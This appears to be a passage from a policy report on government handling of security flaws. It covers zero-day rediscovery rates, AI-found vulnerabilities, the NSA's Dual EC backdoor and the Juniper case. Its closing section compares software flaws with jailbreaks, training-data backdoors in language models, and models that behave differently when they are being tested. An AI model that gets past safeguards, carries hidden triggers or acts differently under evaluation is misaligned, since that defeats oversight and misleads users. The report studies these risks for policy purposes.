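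The gap between the two studies is smaller than it first appears, because the RAND report that gives a loss rate of 5.7 per cent a year also supports one about twice as high. In RAND's lifespan analysis, half of the flaws had become public after 5.07 years. A collection that halves in that time loses about 12.8 per cent a year, almost exactly the other study's revised figure. The 5.7 per cent figure is lower partly because it is the median of very uneven years, and partly because it covers a wider group of exploits, including some whose status the researchers could not establish. The near match is probably luck, given how differently the two teams counted.

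Neither team saw a government's stockpile. The nearest thing to a direct check is the Shadow Brokers leak. Herr and colleagues noted that someone else had already found one of five serious flaws in it, and that flaw had then been patched. They warned against reading much into so small a sample.

### What a yearly rate means for a stockpile

Suppose that each year others find a share *r* of the flaws that are still secret. The chance that a particular flaw stays unique for *t* years is then

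(1 − *r*)^*t*

At RAND's rate, *r* is 0.057, and over five years the result is 0.943 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.75. So if an agency keeps 100 flaws for five years, others will find about 25 of them. Small differences in the yearly rate grow quickly:

| Yearly rate | Basis | Flaws others find in five years, out of 100 | Time until others have found 10 of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
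| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | 25 | 22 months |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | 49 | 9 months |
| 15% | Herr and colleagues, July version, low end | 56 | 8 months |
| 20% | Herr and colleagues, July version, high end | 67 | 6 months |
| 50% | Illustration only | 97 | 2 months |

The formula assumes a constant rate, but the rate probably changes over time. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. RAND's curve also falls fastest in the early years. A flaw that has stayed secret for three years is probably harder to find than a new one, so the formula may overstate its remaining risk. It may also understate the risk to a whole stockpile, because one new search technique can expose many similar flaws at once.

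The effect of rediscovery depends on who finds the flaw. If the maker finds and fixes it, users become safer and the agency only loses a tool, but if a criminal finds it, users are in danger partly because the agency kept quiet. A high rate of rediscovery weakens the case for secrecy in both cases, since the agency can expect either less use from the flaw or more harm from keeping it. The formula leaves out the separate risk of theft, which ended EternalBlue's secrecy.

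### What AI does to the rate

If a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws and outsiders find 50 in the first year, a typical flaw that an agency keeps secret has a 5 per cent chance of being among them. If outsiders find ten times as many, or 500, the chance rises to 50 per cent. The last row of the table could arise this way, although nobody has measured such a rate.

AI may also lead different searchers to the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart thought their low rediscovery rate might reflect the different techniques used by private exploit developers and public bug hunters. They added that even deeply buried flaws could turn up repeatedly if researchers all searched in the same way. When many people run a few similar models over the same code, they search in nearly the same way. AI therefore threatens skill more directly than the other advantages behind NOBUS, because a good model can supply skill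 but not a tap on an undersea cable or the key to someone else's backdoor.

Evidence that searching for flaws had become more productive emerged in 2026. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, and Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to the model to find flaws in their own software. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

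Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) provided the first detailed numbers in May. About 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. An agency keeping a Firefox flaw secret that spring had reason to check whether it still worked.

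Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The numbers shrink at each step from discovery to repair:

- The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
- Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had estimated.
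- Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws.
- Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530.

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, and so pass off a fake bank site as the real one. Such a flaw would be very useful to a spy agency.

Critics have doubted both the numbers and Anthropic's account of them. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), complained that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was withholding details and asking for trust. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In November the security company VulnCheck published a less flattering count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By then Anthropic had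 reported 37,966 findings, of which it had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. It had also withdrawn 419 findings. Attackers were known to have used only two of the 442 flaws that had received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, whereas Anthropic claimed 94.2 per cent accuracy overall.

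These objections cast more doubt on how much good Glasswing has done than on whether AI finds real flaws. Outside reviewers confirmed most of the sample they checked, and Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that AI had found. If Schneier is right that other models do as well as Mythos, an agency's secrets are in more danger, because its adversaries don't need Mythos to find the same flaws. The 1,654 findings marked as duplicates in VulnCheck's count can't serve as a direct measure of rediscovery, because some may be flaws that Anthropic's own scans reported twice.

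Google's threat researchers concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, they also found that flaws discovered with AI are more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, as EternalBlue did. AI therefore seems to be finding the kind of flaw that agencies most want to keep, as well as minor bugs.

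### Does the equities process still fit?

In September 2026, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argued for "moving beyond" the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). They expect AI to find a flood of vulnerabilities, and argue that the government must therefore change how it retains flaws for offensive operations. They also recall that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the maker. Daniel's position carries particular weight because he publicly defended the process for the White House after Heartbleed.

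At RAND's rate, others will have found about 6 of 100 retained flaws by the board's first yearly review. If the rate is 50 per cent a year, they will have found half, and an agency that wanted to keep the risk for each flaw below one in ten would have to reconsider after two months instead of a year. Trey Herr told CyberScoop in 2017 that a high rediscovery rate meant keeping fewer flaws or examining each one more aggressively.

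A serious argument against disclosure is that it does less good when nobody has time to write the patch. Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, that several maintainers were badly short of capacity, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. An agency that discloses a secret flaw adds to the maintainers' workload, and until the patch is out, more people know about the flaw and no user is safer. The government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first, though experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought its promises were overblown.

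However, Anthropic pointed out in May that its patch counts probably missed fixes made without a public notice, and that most of its reports were only weeks old. Companies repairing their own code also move much faster than volunteers. In three weeks, customers of one Anthropic product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with a publicly available model. The backlog is therefore a better excuse for keeping quiet about a flaw in a small volunteer project than about one in Windows. Some finders are shortening their deadlines despite the backlog. Google's Project Zero will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

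Ablon and Bogart observed that if software is full of flaws, disclosing one protects users only modestly, because an attacker can find another. That is a reason to keep flaws secret. But the agency can also find another, and AI lets it do so easily, so it gives up less by disclosing any particular flaw. This reason for disclosure should outweigh the case for secrecy when a flaw could let an attack spread by itself across millions of computers, because the harm from keeping it secret is unusually large and the agency can often reach its target some other way. If AI eventually removes most flaws from important software, as Anthropic hopes, those that remain would be rare, and agencies would be much more reluctant to disclose them.

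### Companies that decide who hears first

The VEP assumes that the government holds the secret. But by May 2026 Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws that it had not yet reported to the code's maintainers. It said it was trying to report them as quickly as possible, and nothing suggests that it wanted to exploit them. But it had to decide which projects to scan, whom to tell first, and how fast to send reports to maintainers who were already overwhelmed. It had also chosen which organisations could use Mythos to search their own software before anyone else could.

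In effect, Anthropic runs its own equities process, weighing the safety of users against the capacity of maintainers. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome because its discoveries advertise its models. Under its policy, it normally makes a flaw public 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. No one else can vote on its decisions or appeal them. However, Anthropic has published how many flaws it found, reported and saw patched, which is more than the US government has done for the VEP.

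OpenAI, by contrast, has a five-stage plan for flaws found by AI that draws on experience with the programming language PHP. Maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. They have to write the patch and usually know which other projects depend on their code. But a company that scans thousands of programs will still hold details of many unfixed flaws at any given time, and a thief who copied them would not need to rediscover the flaws.

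## How a code-breaking agency shaped an encryption standard

EternalBlue exploited a mistake by Microsoft's programmers, whereas the suspected weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) came from the NSA itself. The agency proposed this method of generating random numbers, provided two constants for it, and urged NIST to keep it in a standard that much of the world follows. Several cryptographers who later reviewed the case concluded that the constants very probably contained a backdoor. If they are right, people who followed the government's advice on Dual EC were less safe than those who ignored it.

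The Vulnerabilities Equities Process would not have applied to this case, because it covers flaws that the government learned of after February 2010, and by then the standard was more than three years old.

### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a long secret number. The scrambling method can be public as long as nobody can guess the key, so a computer setting up a secure connection needs a number that no outsider could predict. The computer usually gathers a small amount of real unpredictability, called a seed, and then uses an algorithm to stretch the seed into a long stream of numbers that look random. Dual EC is one such algorithm.

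Someone who can predict the generator's output can read the messages without breaking the encryption. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, far too many to try. But if an eavesdropper knows that the generator could only have produced one of about a million keys, they can try them all on a laptop. The key's real strength is then only about 20 bits, since 2^20 is about a million. The user sees nothing wrong because the encryption itself works correctly.

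### Two constants and a possible secret

Dual EC uses elliptic curves, a kind of mathematics common in modern cryptography. The standard fixed two constants, P and Q, and a hidden number links them. Whoever chooses the constants can start from that number, keep it, and use it with enough of the generator's output to predict what the generator will produce next. No publicly known method lets an outsider find the number from the constants alone, and such a method would break elliptic curve cryptography in general.

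A designer can also choose the constants in a way that proves nobody holds the number. NIST's standard included a procedure for this, but John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on the standard, reported in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that nobody seemed to have used it. The constants look the same whether or not someone holds the number, so users could judge the generator's safety only by knowing where its constants came from.

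### How the algorithm got into the standard

Much of the public account of the drafting comes from *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that includes individual reports by seven outside experts. X9, a committee that writes standards for the financial industry, began drafting a standard for random number generators in 1998 and added Dual EC in 2003. NIST started its own overlapping standard in 2005, with the NSA as a partner, and published it in 2006 with four approved generators. NIST designed two of them, and the NSA contributed the other two, including Dual EC. NIST thanked the NSA's co-authors in the acknowledgements but did not list them as authors.

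In October 2004, NIST staff asked a company called Cygnacom about the constants and were told that the NSA had said not to talk about them. The NSA told NIST that it had generated the constants in a secure, classified way. In January 2005, two cryptographers, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, filed a patent application that described how such constants could give someone an "escrow key", and how to choose constants that would not. Members of the X9 group, which included NIST, knew of the danger that year.

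The algorithm had another defect. Some outputs were slightly more likely than others, and in 2006 researchers showed that the algorithm failed statistical tests for randomness. NIST could have fixed this by discarding more of each output, but the NSA said the fix was unnecessary and NIST agreed. Discarding more would also have made the possible backdoor impractical to use. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who wrote one of the seven reports, thought this might explain the NSA's resistance.

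NIST kept Dual EC because the Defense Department was already using it and because its own staff thought a backdoor unlikely. The NSA wanted existing devices to qualify for government certification. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the panel, found that reason very weak. Two devices can communicate without using the same random number generator, so NIST could have allowed other constants without making any existing device useless. NIST let companies generate their own constants, but it recommended the NSA's pair and required any product seeking certification to include it. NIST knew of nobody who had asked to certify a different pair.

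Limited expertise also played a part. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, and its staff concentrated on the generators they understood better. One staff member told the panel that NIST had asked whether it believed there was a backdoor, when it should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one.

### The warning and the withdrawal

In August 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, presented the problem at Crypto, a major academic conference. Their title referred only to the "possibility" of a back door. After Bruce Schneier wrote about it in Wired that November, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. Waiting for evidence was a problem because the NSA was the organisation most likely to have it and would have had good reason to keep it secret.

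Dual EC therefore stayed in the standard for six more years. Many cryptographers already distrusted it, and it was much slower than the alternatives. In September 2013 The New York Times reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described the NSA's efforts to weaken commercial encryption. The article did not name Dual EC, but it mentioned a 2006 standard with a "fatal weakness" that two Microsoft cryptographers had found in 2007. Within days NIST advised against using the algorithm, and in April 2014 it removed Dual EC from the draft of its revised standard.

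### RSA's reported contract

Reuters (2013) reported that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with the security company RSA. Two people familiar with the deal said it made Dual EC the default generator in BSafe, a toolkit that other companies built into their products. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant RSA division had earned the previous year. RSA adopted the algorithm before NIST approved it, and an official told Reuters that the NSA then cited the algorithm's early use inside the government to argue for approval. If both accounts are right, the NSA may have paid for some of the adoption it later cited in arguing for approval.

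RSA (2013) denied signing a "secret contract" to use a generator it knew was flawed, or ever intending to weaken its products. It said it chose Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and that customers could always pick another generator. It also said it relied on NIST's judgement after the 2007 warning. Felten, writing for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, thought RSA probably had not known of the flaw when it signed. But he pointed out that relying on NIST explained only why RSA kept Dual EC as an option, since NIST never recommended a default. As far as he knew, no other major provider had made Dual EC its default.

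Some former RSA employees told Reuters that officials had misled the company by presenting the algorithm as a secure advance. ASIS's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014) reports that, in a speech the following February, RSA's executive chairman said the company's work with the NSA had been public record for nearly a decade. He referred to the Information Assurance Directorate, the agency's defensive side. RSA could know which directorate it was dealing with and still not know which mission the advice served, a difficulty for any company that works with a dual-role agency.

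### Which products were exposed

A product that contained Dual EC was not necessarily easy to spy on. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Niederhagen and colleagues (2014) tested whether Dual EC could be exploited in software for TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. They did not have the secret number for the NSA's constants, so they substituted their own constants in copies of the software and could then recover the contents of encrypted connections. A summary by several of the same researchers concluded that a sufficiently motivated attacker who held the secret could decrypt chosen targets' traffic.

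The difficulty of using a backdoor varied between RSA's BSafe, Microsoft's SChannel and the free library OpenSSL. According to *Dual EC DRBG*, from Project Bullrun, a website that documents the research, the programs revealed different amounts of the generator's output, and some implementations had bugs. BSafe's documentation described support for a proposed feature called Extended Random, which would have revealed more output and made a backdoor easier to use. But according to Project Bullrun's *Extended Random*, the researchers who spotted this had no evidence that anyone had switched the feature on.

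Counts of products that included Dual EC may overstate how many were affected. NIST told the 2014 panel that more than 50 certified cryptographic modules included it, while Project Bullrun's *Exploitability in TLS* refers to hundreds of certified implementations. Many of those products may never have used Dual EC, because it was only one of the available generators. The peer-reviewed tests showed that eavesdropping was feasible, but not that the NSA had done it.

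### Juniper and the limits of NOBUS

Juniper Networks made NetScreen devices, which organisations, including the US government, used to encrypt traffic between their offices and remote staff. In 2008 it added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the software that runs them, replacing one of the NSA's constants with its own. When the Snowden reports raised doubts about Dual EC in 2013, Juniper told customers that they were safe because it had generated its own constants and a different generator processed Dual EC's output before anything used it.

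Both assurances were wrong by then. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, examined the software after Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. A programming error had kept the other generator from running in the default configuration, and the laboratory that certified the product had missed it. Around 2012, an unknown party had also gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced the company's constant. For more than three years, Juniper's official updates delivered the intruder's constant to its customers. To confirm the danger, the researchers bought a device, installed their own constant and decrypted test connections from recorded traffic.

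Nobody outside Juniper knows whether anyone could read the traffic before 2012. A secret number for the NSA's own pair would not have been enough by itself, because Juniper used a constant of its own. According to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a later version of the study, the company has never explained how it generated that original constant or why it chose Dual EC, despite a congressional hearing.

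The case undermines the idea that a backdoor can be NOBUS, usable by "nobody but us". One leaked NSA document described the agency's altered products this way: "To the consumer and other adversaries, however, the systems' security remains intact." A backdoor with a secret key seems the best candidate for NOBUS, but a rival can take it over without stealing the key. The intruder at Juniper changed the constant so that the backdoor Juniper had already built worked with a different key. The output looked as random as before, so no test of it could have revealed the change.

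The experts who reviewed NIST had disagreed on this point a year earlier. Ronald Rivest of MIT, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, thought the NSA had made a "custom" backdoor that only it could use, as long as it kept the number secret. Felten argued that any such backdoor also made users less safe from criminals and foreign intelligence services. The Juniper case strongly supports Felten's view.

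Dual EC made it easier to hide a means of decryption in ScreenOS. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* points out that building one from scratch normally takes extensive changes, which reviewers are more likely to notice. Because ScreenOS already contained Dual EC, the intruder had to replace little more than one number. An intruder who can rewrite a company's source code can also do harm without Dual EC. Somebody also added a hidden password to ScreenOS, which gave full control of a device.

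### What the evidence establishes about intent

NIST's account shows that the NSA proposed Dual EC, supplied the constants and pressed NIST to keep the algorithm. The leaked documents show that the agency had a programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. The claim that the NSA kept the secret number is an inference, and nobody outside the agency has produced the number.

One innocent explanation is that the NSA generated the constants at random and classified the process out of habit. Steven Lipner, a Microsoft security executive on the panel, saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately tried to weaken the algorithm. But he also saw no good reason for the secrecy, since the NSA could have generated the constants securely and in public. An innocent explanation also has to account for the agency's resistance to a simple repair that would have closed the backdoor,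 and for the reported payment to RSA.

Felten considered a backdoor "highly likely", and Rivest thought it almost certain. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (*Dual EC*, 2015) similarly took the leaked documents to indicate that the algorithm was part of a systematic NSA effort. Their conclusion is much better supported than an innocent explanation, but the evidence is still circumstantial.

The panel was less certain about NIST. Felten believed its staff had acted in good faith. Preneel called NIST negligent but said he had too little information to decide whether it had been complicit.

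The NSA declined to comment on the Reuters story. In early 2015 Michael Wertheimer, then its director of research, wrote in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that the agency should have stopped supporting Dual EC as soon as researchers found the potential for a backdoor, and called its failure to do so regrettable. He did not say that the agency had held the number needed to use such a backdoor.

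### The Data Encryption Standard

The NSA had faced similar suspicions in the 1970s, which turned out to be half right. The National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, consulted the NSA while turning an IBM design called Lucifer into the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The final version had a key of only 56 bits and unexplained changes to its S-boxes, the tables that do much of the scrambling. Outsiders feared that the NSA had weakened both.

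Years later, academic researchers discovered a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis and realised that the S-box changes the NSA had secretly advised protected DES against it. Lipner noted that Lucifer, with its original S-boxes and 128-bit key, would have provided significantly less than 56 bits of security against an adversary who knew the method.

Shortening the key from the 64 bits first proposed to 56 did weaken DES. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so an exhaustive search became 256 times easier. Lipner thought the short key helped to fit the algorithm onto the chips of the day. Felten knew of no technical reason for it and saw it as an early sign of the NSA's mixed motives. Preneel estimated when 56 bits had stopped being adequate by working backwards from NIST's judgement that 80 bits no longer were by 2013. If computing power doubles every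 18 months, the 24-bit difference represents 36 years, so a 56-bit key would have been adequate only until 1977, the year DES came out.

Anyone could see how short the DES key was, argue about it and plan to replace it, but users of Dual EC had no comparable way to measure the danger. The DES S-boxes and the Dual EC constants also looked alike from outside, because the NSA had supplied both without explaining them. Yet the S-boxes protected users, while the constants probably made them vulnerable. Rejecting all of the NSA's advice would therefore have denied users the better S-boxes, while trusting it allowed Dual EC to be adopted.

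### How NIST changed its relations with the NSA

The law required NIST to consult the NSA, and a memorandum between them set out how. Under the 1989 version, a joint working group reviewed NIST's planned security techniques before the public saw them. A dispute could go as high as the president, and NIST could not act until it was resolved. Felten thought this might have given the NSA an effective veto. The 2010 version dropped the dispute procedure but kept the advance review.

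NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST keep seeking the NSA's advice but become able to assess it and, when necessary, reject it. To do so, NIST would need to hire more specialists, involve outside cryptographers, and ask for changes to the consultation requirement where it interfered with this. Individual members wanted to go further. Preneel thought NIST should ideally have no duty to coordinate with the NSA. Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers, compared with the handful NIST had. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether it knew of hidden weaknesses in any other standard, and to treat a refusal to answer as a reason to replace standards the agency had helped develop unless someone could prove them secure.

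A set of elliptic curves that NIST recommended for digital signatures had also come under suspicion, because the NSA had supplied their starting values. NIST knew of no attack that weakened the curves, and Preneel said most experts believed they had no backdoor. But Rivest wanted NIST to replace them with guidance on how users could safely choose their own, and Felten wanted it to generate new ones through a public process. NIST's competition to select the Advanced Encryption Standard, the successor to DES, was a good model for such a process. It was international, and outsiders could attack every candidate.

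By early 2015, Kelsey reported, NIST had decided to name NSA co-authors, identify the agency's contributions, and require public analysis of any algorithm the NSA had developed. It also planned to publish the comments on its drafts and its response to each one. These rules make it harder for the NSA to shape a standard unnoticed, but they cannot reveal a secret number linking a pair of constants. Kelsey thought the procedural changes were mostly not enough to stop another Dual EC. He put more hope in independent expertise, a different culture at NIST, and the changes already under way in its dealings with the NSA.

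## How weaknesses in AI models differ from software flaws

Microsoft corrected the code that EternalBlue exploited, and NIST withdrew Dual EC while leaving the other generators in place. Weaknesses in AI models can seldom be fixed so cleanly. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's output fits its examples. When the model does something dangerous, there is no faulty line to correct. The developer can train the model further, which may change other behaviour too, or add filters that screen requests and answers.

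In *Securing AI* (2022), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn and Wyatt Hoffman argued that fixes for machine learning systems are often incomplete and expensive, and make the systems work less well. They said some systems would stay vulnerable permanently, like old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports, and users would have to do more to protect themselves. They therefore argued that anyone who finds a vulnerability should warn users as well as developers, and explain how to limit the damage. In July 2022, CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held a workshop for company security staff, academics, lawyers and officials. According to CSET's report, most participants wanted to try extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI and saw no need yet to change anti-hacking laws.

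Lohn and Hoffman's claims about fixes have held up better than their view that attacks were too unreliable to be much of a threat. By August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, could cite Russian criminals who had used jailbreaks in hacking. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, wrote that it can be hard to say whether a model has a flaw, because everyone expects models to make mistakes. One unwanted email that gets past a spam filter means little, but a repeatable way of getting past the filter is a flaw. There was no such doubt about EternalBlue, which either ran code on a machine or did not.

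### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak typically wraps a forbidden request in extra text that gets it past a model's safeguards (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) grades jailbreaks by the behaviour they unlock. Minor jailbreaks unlock only behaviour that is probably harmless, narrow ones unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours.

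Anyone who can type to a model can look for a jailbreak, without the source code or a special position on the network. Some models are much harder to jailbreak than others. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models and estimated that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with its tools varied more than a hundredfold between them, according to its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that safeguards were improving but that it could still get past those of every system it tried, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

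A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every customer at once, whereas a Windows patch protects only the computers that install it. But the change may not fully fix the weakness. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and had it identify software flaws, which led the US government to restrict the model temporarily. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

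A good software patch removes a flaw, whereas a filter on an AI model makes each attack less likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are not independent, and a company may notice the repetition. Anthropic said that anything the new classifier let through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

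Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, but developers can still make models harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI traced every weakness it found to a known class of attack for which defences already exist, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a developer can sometimes block a whole class after seeing a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so these are not independent opinions, but the differences between models suggest that developers' effort matters a lot.

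One jailbreak may also work on models from several companies that share no code. A single repair to OpenSSL served every website that Heartbleed had exposed, but when a jailbreak transfers between models, each developer has to build its own defence, and warning only one leaves the others exposed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, therefore treats universal jailbreaks as a coordination problem for the industry.

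Nobody has published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks like those for zero-days. A jailbreak that combines well-known techniques is unlikely to stay secret for long, while a difficult one may last until the developer next changes its safeguards. Using a jailbreak on a hosted model also exposes the whole technique to the company that runs the model, which can search its records for misuse. Even a jailbreak that nobody else discovers loses value as ordinary tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find the software flaw Log4Shell. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero now, because every scanner detects the flaw.

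An agency could use a jailbreak to get hacking help from a commercial model, though it may be able to get a less restricted version from the developer. A jailbreak would be more useful against an AI system that a foreign ministry relies on, if it made the system reveal or do something it shouldn't. The agency's defensive staff would want the same jailbreak blocked to protect ministries at home. No agency has publicly acknowledged keeping a jailbreak for this purpose.

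### Backdoors

A model has a backdoor only if someone put it there, usually by tampering with its training data or weights. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a small number of poisoned documents could create a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes.

The model behaves normally until it meets the trigger, so testers who do not know the trigger have little to look for. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no practical test of its answers would reveal. Only the holder of a secret key can use this backdoor. As with Dual EC's constants, users then have to ask where the model and its data came from.

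If a developer learns of a backdoor, it can retrain the model from scratch on clean data, but this is very expensive for a large model. Additional training is cheaper but may not remove the backdoor. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors they had planted in test models. Repairing the original model also does not fix the models that other companies have already built from it. Lohn and Hoffman warned that adapting models in this way would make it harder to verify whether the original or the adapted versions were secure.

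A well-hidden backdoor could stay secret for as long as people use the model. It comes closer to NOBUS than any other AI model weakness. The Juniper case is a warning against relying on that exclusivity, because an intruder who can alter a model's weights could add their own trigger.

An agency might want a backdoor in a model that a foreign army uses to write code or sort images. To plant one, it would probably have to tamper with data or products that people in its own country use too. If the agency finds a backdoor that someone else planted, it has a strong reason to warn users, who can stop using the model before anyone repairs it.

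### Evaluation gaps

Developers and governments test models before release to learn, for example, how much the models would help an attacker. A test can miss a danger because it covers the wrong tasks or the testers fail to draw out an ability the model has. The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour after release.

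An evaluation gap can endanger people even if nobody attacks the model. A zero-day in a hospital's computers does no damage until someone exploits it. But if a test wrongly indicates that a model gives sound advice about drug doses, the hospital may start to rely on the model, which puts patients at risk from the first day. The harm comes from false assurance, which Juniper's customers also got from the laboratory that certified ScreenOS.

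Finding a gap usually takes better tests or deeper access than the original testers had. The developer may have both, and so may an outside evaluator or a government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department. Users sometimes find gaps by accident. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, so a gap in a company's own tests can go unnoticed.

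Testers have to improve the test, and then the developer has to deal with what the better test finds. An improved test can spread quickly because other people can run it on other models. But if testers publish it in full, developers may train models to pass it, on purpose or by accident. Testers therefore have a defensive reason to keep some details secret, and an agency with a dual role could give that reason sincerely or as a pretext.

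An intelligence agency benefits from a gap in a model's testing mostly by knowing about it. The agency might learn that a rival's model can do more than the rival's own testers believe, or that a foreign army depends on a system that will fail in conditions its tests left out. The advantage lasts until somebody builds a better test or an accident exposes the problem. In the meantime, users at home may be trusting the same test results.

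### Comparison with a zero-day

The entries on secrecy are estimates, except for the zero-day figure, which comes from RAND's study of exploits.

| | Ordinary zero-day | Jailbreak | Backdoor | Evaluation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A mistake in code that the maker doesn't know about | An input that gets past a model's safeguards | Hidden behaviour that somebody planted | A danger that tests miss |
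| Who can find it | Skilled researchers and, increasingly, AI | Anyone with access to the model; some models take much more effort | Whoever planted it; others only with difficulty | People with better tests or deeper access |
| Who can fix it | The maker | The developer, or a company that adds its own filters | The developer, if it learns of the backdoor | The tester fixes the test, the developer fixes the model |
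| Does a fix hold? | Usually, once users install it | Partly; variations may still work | Only full retraining is dependable | Until models or their uses change |
| Does a fix spread? | To every product that uses the repaired code | Rarely; each developer needs its own | Not to models already built from the original | A better test spreads easily, a repaired model does not |
| How long secrecy may last | 6.9 years on average in RAND's sample | Days to months | As long as people use the model | Until a better test or an accident |
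| Use to an agency | Entry to foreign systems | Misusing a rival's AI system, or getting help that a model should refuse | Sabotage or spying through a model that a rival has adopted | Knowing a model's real abilities or failings before others do |

Fixing any of these weaknesses is harder in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot alter or recall copies people have already downloaded. Software makers cannot force customers to install patches either, but most people who run a hospital's computers want the flaws fixed. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it wants the weakness to remain, and can often remove the safeguards by training the model further, without needing a jailbreak. *Policy Pulse* raised the problem of uncontrolled modified copies after CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released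 in April 2026, and judged it about eight months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability.

The benefit of disclosing a weakness in such a model depends on the kind of weakness. If users learn of a backdoor, they can delete their copies. If businesses learn of a jailbreak, they can add filters to the services they have built on the model, but disclosure does not stop anyone who runs the model privately for harmful ends.

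### How companies treat reports

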